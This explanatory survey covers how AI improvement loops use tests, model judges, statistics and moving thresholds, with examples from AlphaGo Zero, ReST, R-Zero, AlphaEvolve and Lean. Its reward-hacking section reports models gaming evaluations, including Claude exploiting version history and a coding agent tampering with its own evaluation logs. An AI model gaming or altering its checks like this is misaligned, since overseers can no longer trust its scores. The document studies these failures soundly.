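# Evaluation signals in AI improvement loops: how tests, judges, statistics and moving thresholds decide what to keep and what to fix

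## How an improvement loop uses evaluation, and the four kinds of signal

An improvement loop is a method for improving an AI system in repeated rounds. In each round, a person or a program proposes a change, tests the changed system, and keeps or drops the change. The system can be a chatbot, a coding agent, a program that searches for proofs, or the model underneath any of these. Language models now write many of the proposals and grade many of the results, so a loop can run with little human attention, and evaluation is often the only thing that keeps a bad change out of the system people use. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the evaluator was the bottleneck in every branch of the field. They argue that "better" always means better according to some evaluator, and that the typical failures of self-improving systems follow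 from this.

### One round of the loop

The version in use when a round starts is the incumbent. The proposed replacement is the candidate. A round goes roughly like this:

1. An engineer or a language model proposes a candidate, for instance by adding a paragraph to the system's instructions.
2. The candidate runs on a set of test cases.
3. A rule or a judge scores each output.
4. A script aggregates the scores into one number, or a few.
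5. The script compares that number with a bar.
6. A candidate that clears the bar becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the old incumbent stays.
7. Someone, or another model, reads the failures and works out what to change next.

OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, a tutorial from May 2026, goes through most of these steps with an agent that reviews a fictional company's financial documents. Five runs produce traces, full logs of what the agent did. People and a language model comment on the traces, software turns the comments into a test suite, and the suite checks the agent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then gets a list of changes to make.

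*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a loop can change, the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and the scaffold around the model (its prompts, memory, tools and control code). Updating weights is slow and expensive, but the gains can carry over to many tasks. Editing the scaffold is quick and easy to undo, but the edits may not help much beyond one benchmark's tooling. Some agents rewrite their entire source code, and the new code usually has to pass unit tests, regression tests and safety checks before it replaces the old.

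### Gate and feedback

Evaluation does two jobs in the loop. As a gate, it decides whether to accept the candidate, which takes only a yes or no. As feedback, it guides the next proposal, so it has to show which cases failed and preferably why. The literature often doesn't separate the two. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines feedback as the information that evaluates outcomes, identifies deficiencies and guides later changes, which covers both jobs. The distinction matters because a test that does one job well can be nearly useless for the other.

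A gate should be rigid. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) recommends that developers write the gate before the feature it checks, that code decide whether a change passes without a reviewer interpreting the result, and that every change also pass all earlier gates. Writing the gate first prevents the person or system proposing the change from choosing the target afterwards.

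But a verdict alone gives little guidance on what to fix. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe a common trap: developers run a large benchmark on a coding agent, see the composite score move by a few points, and can't tell why. They recommend adding small checks on single actions, such as whether the agent runs the validator after editing a build file. When such a check fails, the fault is obvious. They also sketch a loop in which a language model edits its own system prompt until a failing test passes. That test provides the feedback, while the rest of the suite serves as a gate against changes that break something else.

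*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) measures how much detailed feedback helps in a setting small enough to check exhaustively. A search procedure had to repair tiny programs made of AND, OR and XOR operations, with 2,187 possible targets in the largest version. A search that used only the accept-or-reject verdict needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average. A search that also used counterexamples (inputs on which a rejected program gave the wrong answer) needed about 10, because it could skip every other program that failed on the same inputs. Both searches could solve exactly the same tasks, and the standard for accepting a program did not change. The guided search saved checker calls, but it still had to do its own work to filter candidates.

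Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, found hardly any such benefit in a small pilot. Their agent worked on an open-ended task, and a user simulator measured the results. The agent's mean output was 110.0 when it received only the verdict and 113.0 when it also received the simulator's numbers. A plausible explanation is that a usage figure rules out very few candidates, while a counterexample rules out many at once.

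Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, makes a related distinction between two kinds of test suite. Regression tests check whether the agent can still do everything it used to do. Their pass rate should be near 100%, so any drop means that something broke, and this makes them suitable as a gate. Capability tests measure what the agent can do at all. They should start with a low pass rate, on tasks the agent struggles with, so that they produce plenty of failures to learn from. Once the agent passes nearly all of them, few failures remain to learn from, and a team can move the tests into the regression suite.

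### Four kinds of signal, stacked

A deterministic check is a fixed rule that runs as code, such as a unit test or a format check. It takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same output, which makes it easy to debug, but a badly written rule also repeats its errors consistently. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. Among other faults, the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After the team fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%.

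A model-based judge is an AI model that scores or compares outputs, usually against written criteria. It can grade qualities that no simple rule captures, such as whether an explanation is clear. It costs more than a rule, may grade the same outputs differently from one run to the next, needs calibration against human graders, and can be fooled. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness, such as proof checkers, and "judge" for those without one. They rank proof checkers above program tests, tests above judges, and judges above a model's confidence in itself. Self-improvement has worked best with evaluators near the top of that ranking, although they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

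A statistical metric is a number computed over many cases, such as a pass rate or a win rate. It has sampling error because a different set of cases would give a somewhat different number. The result also depends on how success is counted. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, but in all three only about 42% of the time. For a customer-facing agent, the lower figure is usually the relevant one.

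A moving threshold is a pass mark that changes during the improvement loop, unlike a fixed threshold such as "at least 90%". It may follow a schedule, rise as the incumbent gets stronger, or change because someone revises a policy.

These kinds of signal build on one another. Usually, a rule or a judge scores each output, a statistic such as a pass rate combines the scores, and a fixed or moving threshold turns the statistic into a decision.

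An improvement loop can also combine rules and judges to evaluate a single output. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) studied a live business-analysis agent. A language model answered narrow factual questions about each conversation, such as whether the user had to repeat a request, and fixed rules then used the answers to label the conversation's outcome. Labels based on two different models' answers agreed more than labels the models assigned directly, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 against 0.63. This agreement does not show that the labels were correct, and the study had no human-labelled set to check them against.

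### A support assistant with 100 test cases

A hypothetical support assistant for an online shop has a test set of 40 questions about refunds, 40 about deliveries and 20 about cancellations. An engineer adds a detailed paragraph about the refund policy to the assistant's prompt. A format check requires every reply to contain a link to the customer's order. A judge reads the replies that have the link, marks each as helpful or unhelpful, and gives a one-sentence reason. A case passes if the reply has the link and the judge marks it helpful. The new prompt replaces the old one only if its pass rate is higher.

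The incumbent passes 78 cases. Of the candidate's 100 replies, 97 contain the link, and the judge marks 81 of those as helpful.

| Category | Cases | Incumbent passes | Candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 40 | 26 | 34 |
| Deliveries | 40 | 34 | 34 |
| Cancellations | 20 | 18 | 13 |
| All | 100 | 78 | 81 |

When the result is used as a gate, the loop accepts the candidate. The rule here is greedy acceptance, which keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on these cases. In the next round, a candidate must score above 81%.

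As feedback, the same run gives a list of 19 failures. Three replies lacked the link, all of them about deliveries, so the delivery template may be faulty. Seven of the other 16 failures concern cancellations, and according to the judge's reasons, the assistant recited the refund policy to people who only wanted to cancel. Compared with the incumbent, the candidate fixed nine cases and broke six, five of them cancellations. The engineer should probably restrict the new paragraph to refund questions, which the 81% score alone could not have shown.

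*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for accepting a candidate. The average score must rise by a minimum amount, and no category may fall more than a set tolerance below an anchor. The anchor can be the incumbent's score, the starting version's score, or the best score the category has reached so far. With a tolerance of 5 points, the rule would reject the support candidate under any of the three anchors, because its score on cancellations fell from 90% to 65%.

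The anchors give different results when the damage is gradual. Suppose each of five edits raises the average but lowers the cancellations score by 5 points. A gate anchored to the incumbent compares each edit only with the version just before it, so it accepts all five, and the cancellations score falls by 25 points. A gate anchored to the starting version stops the decline after the first loss. In Hamm and Zhang's prompt-editing experiments, loops without an anchor lost a category at some point in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose. With the starting or best-so-far anchor, this happened in none of 30. However, the stricter gates accept fewer changes.

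### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

A false acceptance means keeping a candidate that isn't really better than the incumbent, and a missed improvement means rejecting one that is. The support candidate could well be a false acceptance, even if cancellations don't matter. Fifteen cases had a different verdict under the candidate, nine of them for the better. If the candidate and the incumbent were equally good, a result at least that favorable would occur about 30% of the time, the same chance as getting nine or more heads in fifteen tosses of a fair coin.

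Park and Choi observed both errors in one gate. Their agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the user simulator showed no gain or a loss in 56% of them. They then had a strong judge decide what to accept, with access to the full text of the work and the latest changes. Of the cycles it accepted, 44% were regressions, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. The percentages are rough because there were so few cycles, but the pattern makes sense because success depended on how the simulated users reacted, and the judge could see only text. The judge made no false acceptances on a comparison task where the text itself showed whether the work had succeeded.

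A team can measure both errors before it relies on a gate. Ren and Ahn split their agent's real users into random halves 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any alarm was false and in practice would have blocked a harmless release. A test that treated every exchange as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users can shift a rate. When they grouped the data by user and recalibrated the thresholds, the figure fell to 4.5%.

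They also planted defects in the logs to see what the gate would miss. It caught a rise in failed answers 80% of the time only once the rise reached 3.2 percentage points, nearly doubling the base rate of 3.6%. A rise in users repeating their requests had to reach 18.1 points to be caught as often.

With a fixed amount of test data, a stricter acceptance threshold reduces false acceptances but misses more improvements. Small errors can also accumulate over a long run. *Regimes* (2026) describes a gate that blocks any candidate whose measured score falls below the current system's. The paper acknowledges that a series of accepted changes, each within the noise, can still leave the final system no better than an intermediate one.

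### Selection sets and held-out sets

The selection set contains the cases whose scores decide which candidate survives. Every round that reuses these cases makes the scores a little less trustworthy, because some candidates survive by suiting those particular cases. A held-out set contains cases that the loop never uses for selection or feedback. Suppose the support assistant starts at 78% on both sets and after twenty rounds reaches 90% on the selection set and 84% on the held-out set. The real gain is 6 points, half of what the selection set shows.

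Hamm and Zhang go further and split the data four ways. The proposer sees one set in full and learns from the failures on it. It may use a second set to screen its own drafts. The gate uses a third, the certification set, and returns only "accept" or "reject" to the proposer. The fourth, the test set, stays untouched until the end. Even these verdicts leak some information about the certification set, so Hamm and Zhang replace that set after a certain number of acceptances.

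*Regimes* uses a simpler arrangement: a candidate must pass a gate on familiar cases, then gets one try on a separate confirmation set. This limits the leak, but a set used to reject candidates is no longer strictly held out, so an unbiased final figure requires cases that never influenced any decision.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the intended task better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) define it in nearly the same way, as exploiting gaps or weaknesses in the evaluation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure stops tracking its target once people or programs optimize hard for the measure.

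A model can game an evaluation without any bad intent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left by earlier attempts. How often models exploit evaluations seems to depend partly on their training. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring at a rate of 0.6% and a related model with further reinforcement learning did so at 13.9%, though the comparison covers only one model family and one protocol.

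A held-out set gives little protection against a flaw in the judge. If the support assistant's judge overrates apologies, the loop will favour prompts that produce a lot of them, and the same judge will overrate them on new cases too. The score then rises on both sets while customers get no more help than before. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend reporting final results with a different judge, or different criteria, from the one that drove the updates. Anthropic's staff don't trust a score until someone has looked into the test and read some of the transcripts, which is a cruder rule and harder to automate.

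## Thresholds that move with the system: AlphaGo Zero's match test and ReST's rising filter

A fixed pass mark becomes less useful as a system improves. If the support assistant only had to pass 75 of its 100 cases, the incumbent with 78 would already pass, and so could a slightly worse replacement. A moving threshold avoids this. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, set its threshold relative to the strength of its own best version. ReST, a 2023 training method from Google DeepMind, raised its threshold on a schedule. Thresholds can also move to keep a run within an error budget or because a company revises its safety policy, but in these two systems the movement is part of training.

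### AlphaGo Zero's match test

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a tree search used the network to look ahead. The network then trained on the finished games.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe three processes that ran in parallel. A trainer kept updating the network on recent games and saved a copy, or checkpoint, every 1,000 steps. An evaluator made each checkpoint play 400 games against the best network so far. A checkpoint that won more than 55% of them became the new best network. The self-play process used the best network to generate 25,000 games per iteration.

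Each winner also became the opponent that later checkpoints had to beat, so the opponent got stronger with every replacement while the required win rate stayed at 55%. On the Elo scale, which turns win rates into ratings, winning 55% of games means a lead of about 35 points. Ten replacements at that margin would add up to about 350 points, or an 88% win rate against the first network replaced, provided that gains in strength add up this way.

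The margin was meant "to avoid selecting on noise alone". A checkpoint needed at least 221 wins in 400 games to pass. One exactly as strong as the incumbent wins 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so 221 wins is about two standard deviations above its average, and it passes about 2% of the time. A checkpoint whose true win rate is 55% averages 220 wins, one too few, and passes about 48% of the time.

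This gate is strict. A checkpoint with a true win rate of 52% fails nine times out of ten, which in many loops would waste a lot of good work. AlphaGo Zero lost less because the gate only determined which network generated the self-play games. A rejection didn't undo any training, which continued from the rejected checkpoint, and another attempt followed 1,000 steps later.

Frequent testing also lets more checkpoints pass by luck. The main three-day run had 700,000 training steps, and so about 700 checkpoints. If each had been exactly as strong as its opponent, about 14 would have passed. That would have done little harm, because replacing a network with an equal one changes little, and a network that truly wins only 48% of games passes about 0.2% of the time. These figures assume independent games. In evaluation games the program always chose the move its search had visited most, so some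 games may have resembled each other, and the real error rates could have been higher.

### Why AlphaZero dropped the test

In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a more general program that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It had no match test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that was updated continually, "rather than waiting for an iteration to complete", and self-play always used the latest version.

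Removing the match test lets every improvement reach the training data immediately. With the test, self-play games come from an older network until a checkpoint wins its match, so small improvements can wait for many rounds. Removing it also saves a little computing power. At 400 games for each of 700 checkpoints, AlphaGo Zero's evaluator would have played 280,000 games, about 6% as many as the 4.9 million in self-play.

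AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, calls this a slight advantage and notes that AlphaZero, unlike its predecessor, did not exploit the symmetries of the Go board. AlphaZero reached this level without a gate, but we can't tell from the match whether removing the gate made it stronger, because it also trained on batches twice as large.

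### KataGo's lighter gate

KataGo, an open-source Go program, kept the test in a looser form. As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains, a candidate had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current network. The difference between the two rules is larger than it looks:

| Candidate's true win rate | Passes AlphaGo Zero's test | Passes KataGo's test |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | under 0.01% | 9% |
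| 48% | 0.2% | 31% |
| 50% | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99% |

KataGo's gate lets through most small improvements and many small regressions. It reliably blocks only candidates that are clearly worse. In the main 19-day run, the gate used 2 of the run's maximum of 28 GPUs.

KataGo's developers now treat even this test as optional. According to *Selfplay Training*, the project's guide for people training their own networks, the loop runs faster without the test, uses less computing power and still works perfectly well. The guide recommends the test mainly at the start of a run, to help engineers debug the training setup and confirm that the network is getting stronger.

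Wu also trained KataGo to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end of the game, because the result alone gives the network little to learn from. After a loss, the errors in that prediction show which region the network misjudged.

### What can go wrong without the test

A self-play loop with no gate can get worse without anyone noticing, because a network that plays itself wins half its games whether it is strong or weak. A bad update may also do lasting damage, because the weaker network generates the next batch of training data. In practice the loop often recovers, because training continues and soon produces a new version. A team that drops the gate still needs occasional matches against older versions or other programs, and DeepMind ran such matches to track AlphaZero's progress.

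Even with the gate, a new network can lose to an earlier one. Network B may beat A, and C may beat B, while C loses to A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A test against only the latest incumbent accepts both replacements. Self-play can also distort ratings, so Silver and colleagues included earlier versions' matches against human professionals in AlphaGo Zero's final ratings, which would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

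KataGo is the best-known example of the gap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained opponents specifically to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and succeeded. A match between KataGo and its previous network would probably have missed the weakness, because both had learned from the same self-play training. Using more varied opponents and keeping some old ones would help. Hamm and Zhang use the starting version as an anchor for the same reason.

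### ReST's rising filter

In AlphaGo Zero the threshold applied to whole networks. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, applied one to individual training examples. They worked on machine translation, and their method alternates between two kinds of step:

1. In a Grow step, the model writes many translations of each source sentence. A reward model, a neural network that estimates how people would rate a translation, scores them all.
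2. In an Improve step, a filter keeps the translations that score above a threshold, and the model trains on those.
3. The threshold goes up, and the Improve step repeats on the same batch of translations.
4. After several Improve steps, the improved model writes a new batch.

For a source sentence x, a translation y and a threshold τ, the filter is

F(x, y; τ) = 1 if R(x, y) > τ, and 0 otherwise,

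where R is the reward model's score. Training minimizes the average of F(x, y; τ) · L(x, y; θ), where L is the ordinary training loss and θ stands for the model's weights. A translation below the threshold gets a weight of zero and drops out. The original human translations stay in the pool, but they have to pass the filter too.

Scores were scaled from 0 to 1, and the threshold rose from 0 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and then 0.99. Suppose the model writes four translations of a sentence, with scores of 0.65, 0.78, 0.92 and 0.97. The filter keeps three of them at 0.7, two at 0.9, one at 0.95 and none at 0.99.

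The first real threshold has to be above the model's average score from the reward model. A model trained to imitate only the examples that pass should then score higher on average. Once it does, more of its outputs pass the old threshold, so the next one has to be higher.

Each time the filter rises, less data remains. Small datasets make overfitting more likely, so Gulcehre and colleagues lowered the learning rate at each step. A single cut-off for all sentences can also remove every translation of a difficult sentence, so the model stops training on the hardest cases. They tried keeping the top-scoring share of translations for each sentence instead. Stricter filtering helped here too, but the gains levelled off after the 90th percentile, and the overall results were similar to those with a single cut-off.

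### Translation scores and human raters

On IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English benchmark, the average reward on a scale of 0 to 100 was as follows:

| Training method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 71.6 |

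Training on the model's own unfiltered output gained only one point. Filtering it with rising thresholds gained another 5.9, so most of the gain came from filtering. Online reinforcement learning, which keeps generating and scoring new outputs during training, barely beat the starting model. It also lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while ReST's BLEU score didn't change. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest the drop may be a sign of reward hacking.

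ReST's scores also deserve some suspicion. ReST used the same reward model to filter the training examples, select which checkpoint to keep, and compute the scores in the table, so even new evaluation sentences could not expose the reward model's biases.

As an independent check, human raters compared translations from the starting model and a version of ReST side by side, scoring each from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST beat the starting model, but the raters ranked the versions differently from the reward model. They scored a single Grow step highest, even though the reward kept rising with more steps. The second Grow step had added 5.3 points of reward on IWSLT, but there is little reason to believe that readers would have noticed a benefit.

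The reward model sometimes gave a translation a higher score when the sentence appeared twice, regardless of its quality. It was also erratic on poor translations, probably because it had learned mostly from good ones. In one experiment, the improved model wrote 200 translations per sentence and the reward model picked the best, which reached the maximum score and beat the human reference translations. Raising the threshold can't distinguish between translations that already have the maximum score.

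Gulcehre and colleagues suggest, as future work, retraining the reward model between Grow steps on new human ratings of the latest outputs. This would update the judge along with the threshold, but each round would require more human labour.

### Keeping tasks near the edge of ability

More recent methods often adjust task difficulty. A model learns very little from tasks it always or never solves, and the set of such tasks changes as the model improves.

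ByteDance Seed's *DAPO*, a 2025 reinforcement learning system, handles this with a filter. The model answers each prompt several times and learns from the differences in reward between its answers. If the answers are all right or all wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so *DAPO* drops the prompt from that round of training. With 16 answers per prompt, a prompt the model gets right half the time will almost never be dropped, while one it gets right 95% of the time will be dropped in 44% of rounds. The cut-off therefore follows the model's ability without anyone setting a schedule.

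With this system, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, in half the training steps of an earlier DeepSeek system. The filter was one of several training changes, so its contribution to that gain is unclear.

Filtering needs a supply of prompts that the model hasn't yet mastered. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have a model write its own. They start with two copies of one language model. The challenger writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each of them ten times. There is no answer key, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger's reward is

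r = 1 − 2 · |p − 1/2|.

The challenger earns the full reward of 1 for a question when five out of ten answers match, 0.6 when seven match, and nothing when all ten match. It also loses reward for questions that are too similar to one another. After training, the challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those with three to seven matching answers. The cycle then repeats with the stronger solver.

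The questions got harder as the solver improved. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 sampled questions from each of the first three rounds and treated its answers as correct. The solvers that the challenger had trained against in those rounds got 48%, 53% and 45% right, so each new set was about as hard for its intended solver as the one before. The solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's.

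The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds (one table gives 49.9), with most of the gain in the first round. Without the three-to-seven filter, the final mathematics score was 47.4, and a separate general reasoning score fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

But the solver's most common answer is least reliable on the questions that split its votes. Measured against GPT-4o, the accuracy of the training labels fell from 79% in the first round to 69% and then 63%. In the fourth round the mathematics score dropped to 46.5. A smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. The worsening labels probably contributed to these declines, but larger models declined later, so model size matters too.

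Other systems also adjust difficulty to the solver, but get their answers from different sources. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), where the solver is a search agent, the question writer gets less reward for easy questions as the solver improves. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has one model write and solve programming tasks and checks the answers by running the code, so its labels shouldn't decay in the same way. But in Huang and colleagues' tests, it scored below R-Zero on mathematics for all four models, although it did better on general reasoning for one of them. Something besides reliable labels evidently matters too, and the programming tasks may have been less useful practice for mathematics.

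R-Zero uses a threshold to choose which questions to train on, but it has no test for whether the newly trained solver should replace the old one. A match test like AlphaGo Zero's, run on mathematics problems with known answers, could have kept the third-round solver when the fourth-round solver turned out worse.

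## Exact scoring in program and proof search: AlphaEvolve and Lean

R-Zero's training labels got worse because it had no answer key and had to use the solver's own votes instead. Some problems can be scored without an answer key. A short program can check whether a new way to pack spheres or multiply matrices works and how good it is, and a proof checker can do much the same for a mathematical argument. Deterministic evaluation works best on tasks like these, and loops that use it have beaten mathematical records that stood for decades.

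### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite a program again and again to raise its score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop roughly as follows:

1. The user writes an evaluation function, a piece of code that tests a candidate program and returns one or more numbers. Higher is better.
2. The user supplies a complete starting program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that the models may rewrite.
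3. The system draws some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
4. A language model proposes an edit, as a list of passages to find and replace.
5. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluation function on the new program.
6. Promising programs go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

In a search for large graphs with some property, for example, the evaluation function runs the candidate program to get a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. The models aren't allowed to rewrite this function, which is a sensible precaution because a coding agent in another project tampered with its own evaluation logs.

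AlphaEvolve keeps a database of many programs, with some deliberate variety among them, rather than a single current best. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, reports that only correct programs with a high rank return to the database. Rank depends on the score and on differences in length and complexity. AlphaEvolve can keep a slightly worse program with an unusual idea and build on it later, whereas greedy acceptance would discard it.

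### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Evaluating one program can take seconds or, for some tasks, around 100 hours of computing time. Users can therefore arrange the tests in a cascade of increasingly difficult stages. A program reaches the next stage only if it did well enough in all the earlier ones.

Suppose the models write 1,000 programs, a full test takes 100 hours, and a quick test takes one hour. Testing every program in full would take 100,000 hours. If the quick test runs first and removes 90% of them, the total falls to 1,000 + 100 × 100 = 11,000 hours.

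Every candidate that passes the early tests in a cascade must still pass the full test, so the cascade doesn't lower the standard for acceptance. But it can miss improvements. For example, a sorting method that takes a long time to set up but handles long lists well looks slow on short lists, so a quick test on short lists would reject it before it was tried on long ones.

Some qualities, such as a program's simplicity, are hard to express in an evaluation function, so AlphaEvolve can ask a language model to grade them. It can use the grade alongside the other scores to choose which programs to build on, or use it to discard programs that fail the criterion. This use of a judge is fairly safe as long as correctness stays a hard requirement, because a lenient judge can then let through a convoluted program but not an incorrect one.

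### Results, and what the scores covered

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64, and Strassen's method from 1969, applied twice, needs 49. Unlike earlier methods that need fewer than 49, AlphaEvolve's also works on larger matrices by treating blocks as single numbers. On 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it would use about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

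A numerical search can come very close to a valid method without reaching one. The evaluator therefore rounded every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that numerical error could not make an invalid method look valid.

AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes in all. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Some gains were tiny, such as lowering the best known bound for a Paul Erdős problem about overlapping sets from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Because the score is exact, even a gain this small counts, whereas nobody could tell it from luck if the score were noisy.

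Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure, where the scores covered less of what the engineers cared about:

| Task | Score during the search | Further check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Performance in a simulator, on past workloads | Recent workloads not used in the search, then measurements after rollout | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
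| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | Running time on half of the collected input sizes | The other half | 23% faster on average |
| FlashAttention code for running a model on GPUs | Running time, with correctness tested on random inputs | Human experts confirmed correctness for all inputs | 32% faster |

The 48-multiplication method is correct for every pair of 4 × 4 matrices, so it needed no held-out set. A scheduling rule that works well on last month's jobs may work badly on next month's, so its simulator score is a statistical metric, even though a fixed program computes it. The unseen workloads served as its held-out set. The 23% speedup is an average across all kernels (small, heavily used pieces of code), so it doesn't show how much of the gain carried over to the unseen half.

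The engineers also limited what a bad candidate could break. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that can already run the job, and the matrix multiplication edits only changed how the code divides the work. A poor candidate could waste time or capacity, but it couldn't make the result of a matrix multiplication wrong.

### What the ablations tested

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with one part removed at a time, on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. They averaged three runs per setting and concluded that every part they tested made a significant difference.

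In the most relevant test of AlphaEvolve, the language model received the same starting program every time instead of its own earlier successes. The scores could still identify the best program, but they no longer affected what the model wrote next. Performance fell on both tasks, so the scores had been helping the model write better programs as well as selecting the best one. Removing background information from the prompt also lowered performance on both tasks. On matrix multiplication alone, results got worse when the system used only a small model, when it could edit only one function, and when models no longer wrote some of the prompt instructions.

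None of these tests removed the cascade or the model-written grades, so it's unclear how much either contributes.

Exact scores also make it easier for outsiders to compare systems, because nobody has to agree on a judge. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. With matched settings and budgets, it beat two other open-source systems on 6 of 9 problems.

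### Lean as a gate

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones and the stated assumptions. This check needs no pass mark and has no sampling error, so Lean is close to a limiting case of a deterministic gate.

Lean itself can still have bugs, and in 2026 developers fixed one that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false proof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean* that the design limits this danger in two ways. Only a small core program, the kernel, has to be trustworthy. Users can also export a proof and check it with independent software, so a false proof would have to get past two different programs.

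Lean's proof checking is most valuable when a system makes many attempts. In 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open mathematics problems, and it produced solutions or progress on 372, leaving roughly 3,600 failures. If a reviewer wrongly approved 1% of those failures, about 36 false results would be accepted along with the real ones. When Lean checks the proofs, the number of attempts hardly matters, provided that the statements being proved are right.

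Several recent systems build their search around such a checker. The startup Axiom's AxiomProver translates a problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker then verifies every step, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus also searches for proofs and checks them with a program. Zhang (2026) reported in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that it solved nine open problems posed by Erdős.

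In November 2026, DeepMind combined the search for faster programs with formal proof. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how teams of AI agents improved quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Shirobokov had also worked on AlphaEvolve. According to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times*, the agents made some operations up to 290 times more efficient and proved the algorithms correct in Lean.

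### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published the results on those 372 problems on October 6, 2026, as 722 manuscripts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put full solutions at 63% and solutions of special cases at another 27%.

OpenAI did not require a Lean proof for every result in this release. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* offers Lean versions of many of the proofs and says more will follow as they become available. The repository's notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Ten earlier OpenAI results all came with Lean certificates, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

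About 45% of the October papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, according to the Xena post.

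This is weak evidence that the Lean papers are more reliable, because there was only one original mistake, and a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would have had a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code. A better argument is that a sign error breaks a step in the proof, and Lean rejects proofs with broken steps. Fourteen other manuscripts also needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

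### When the test and the goal come apart

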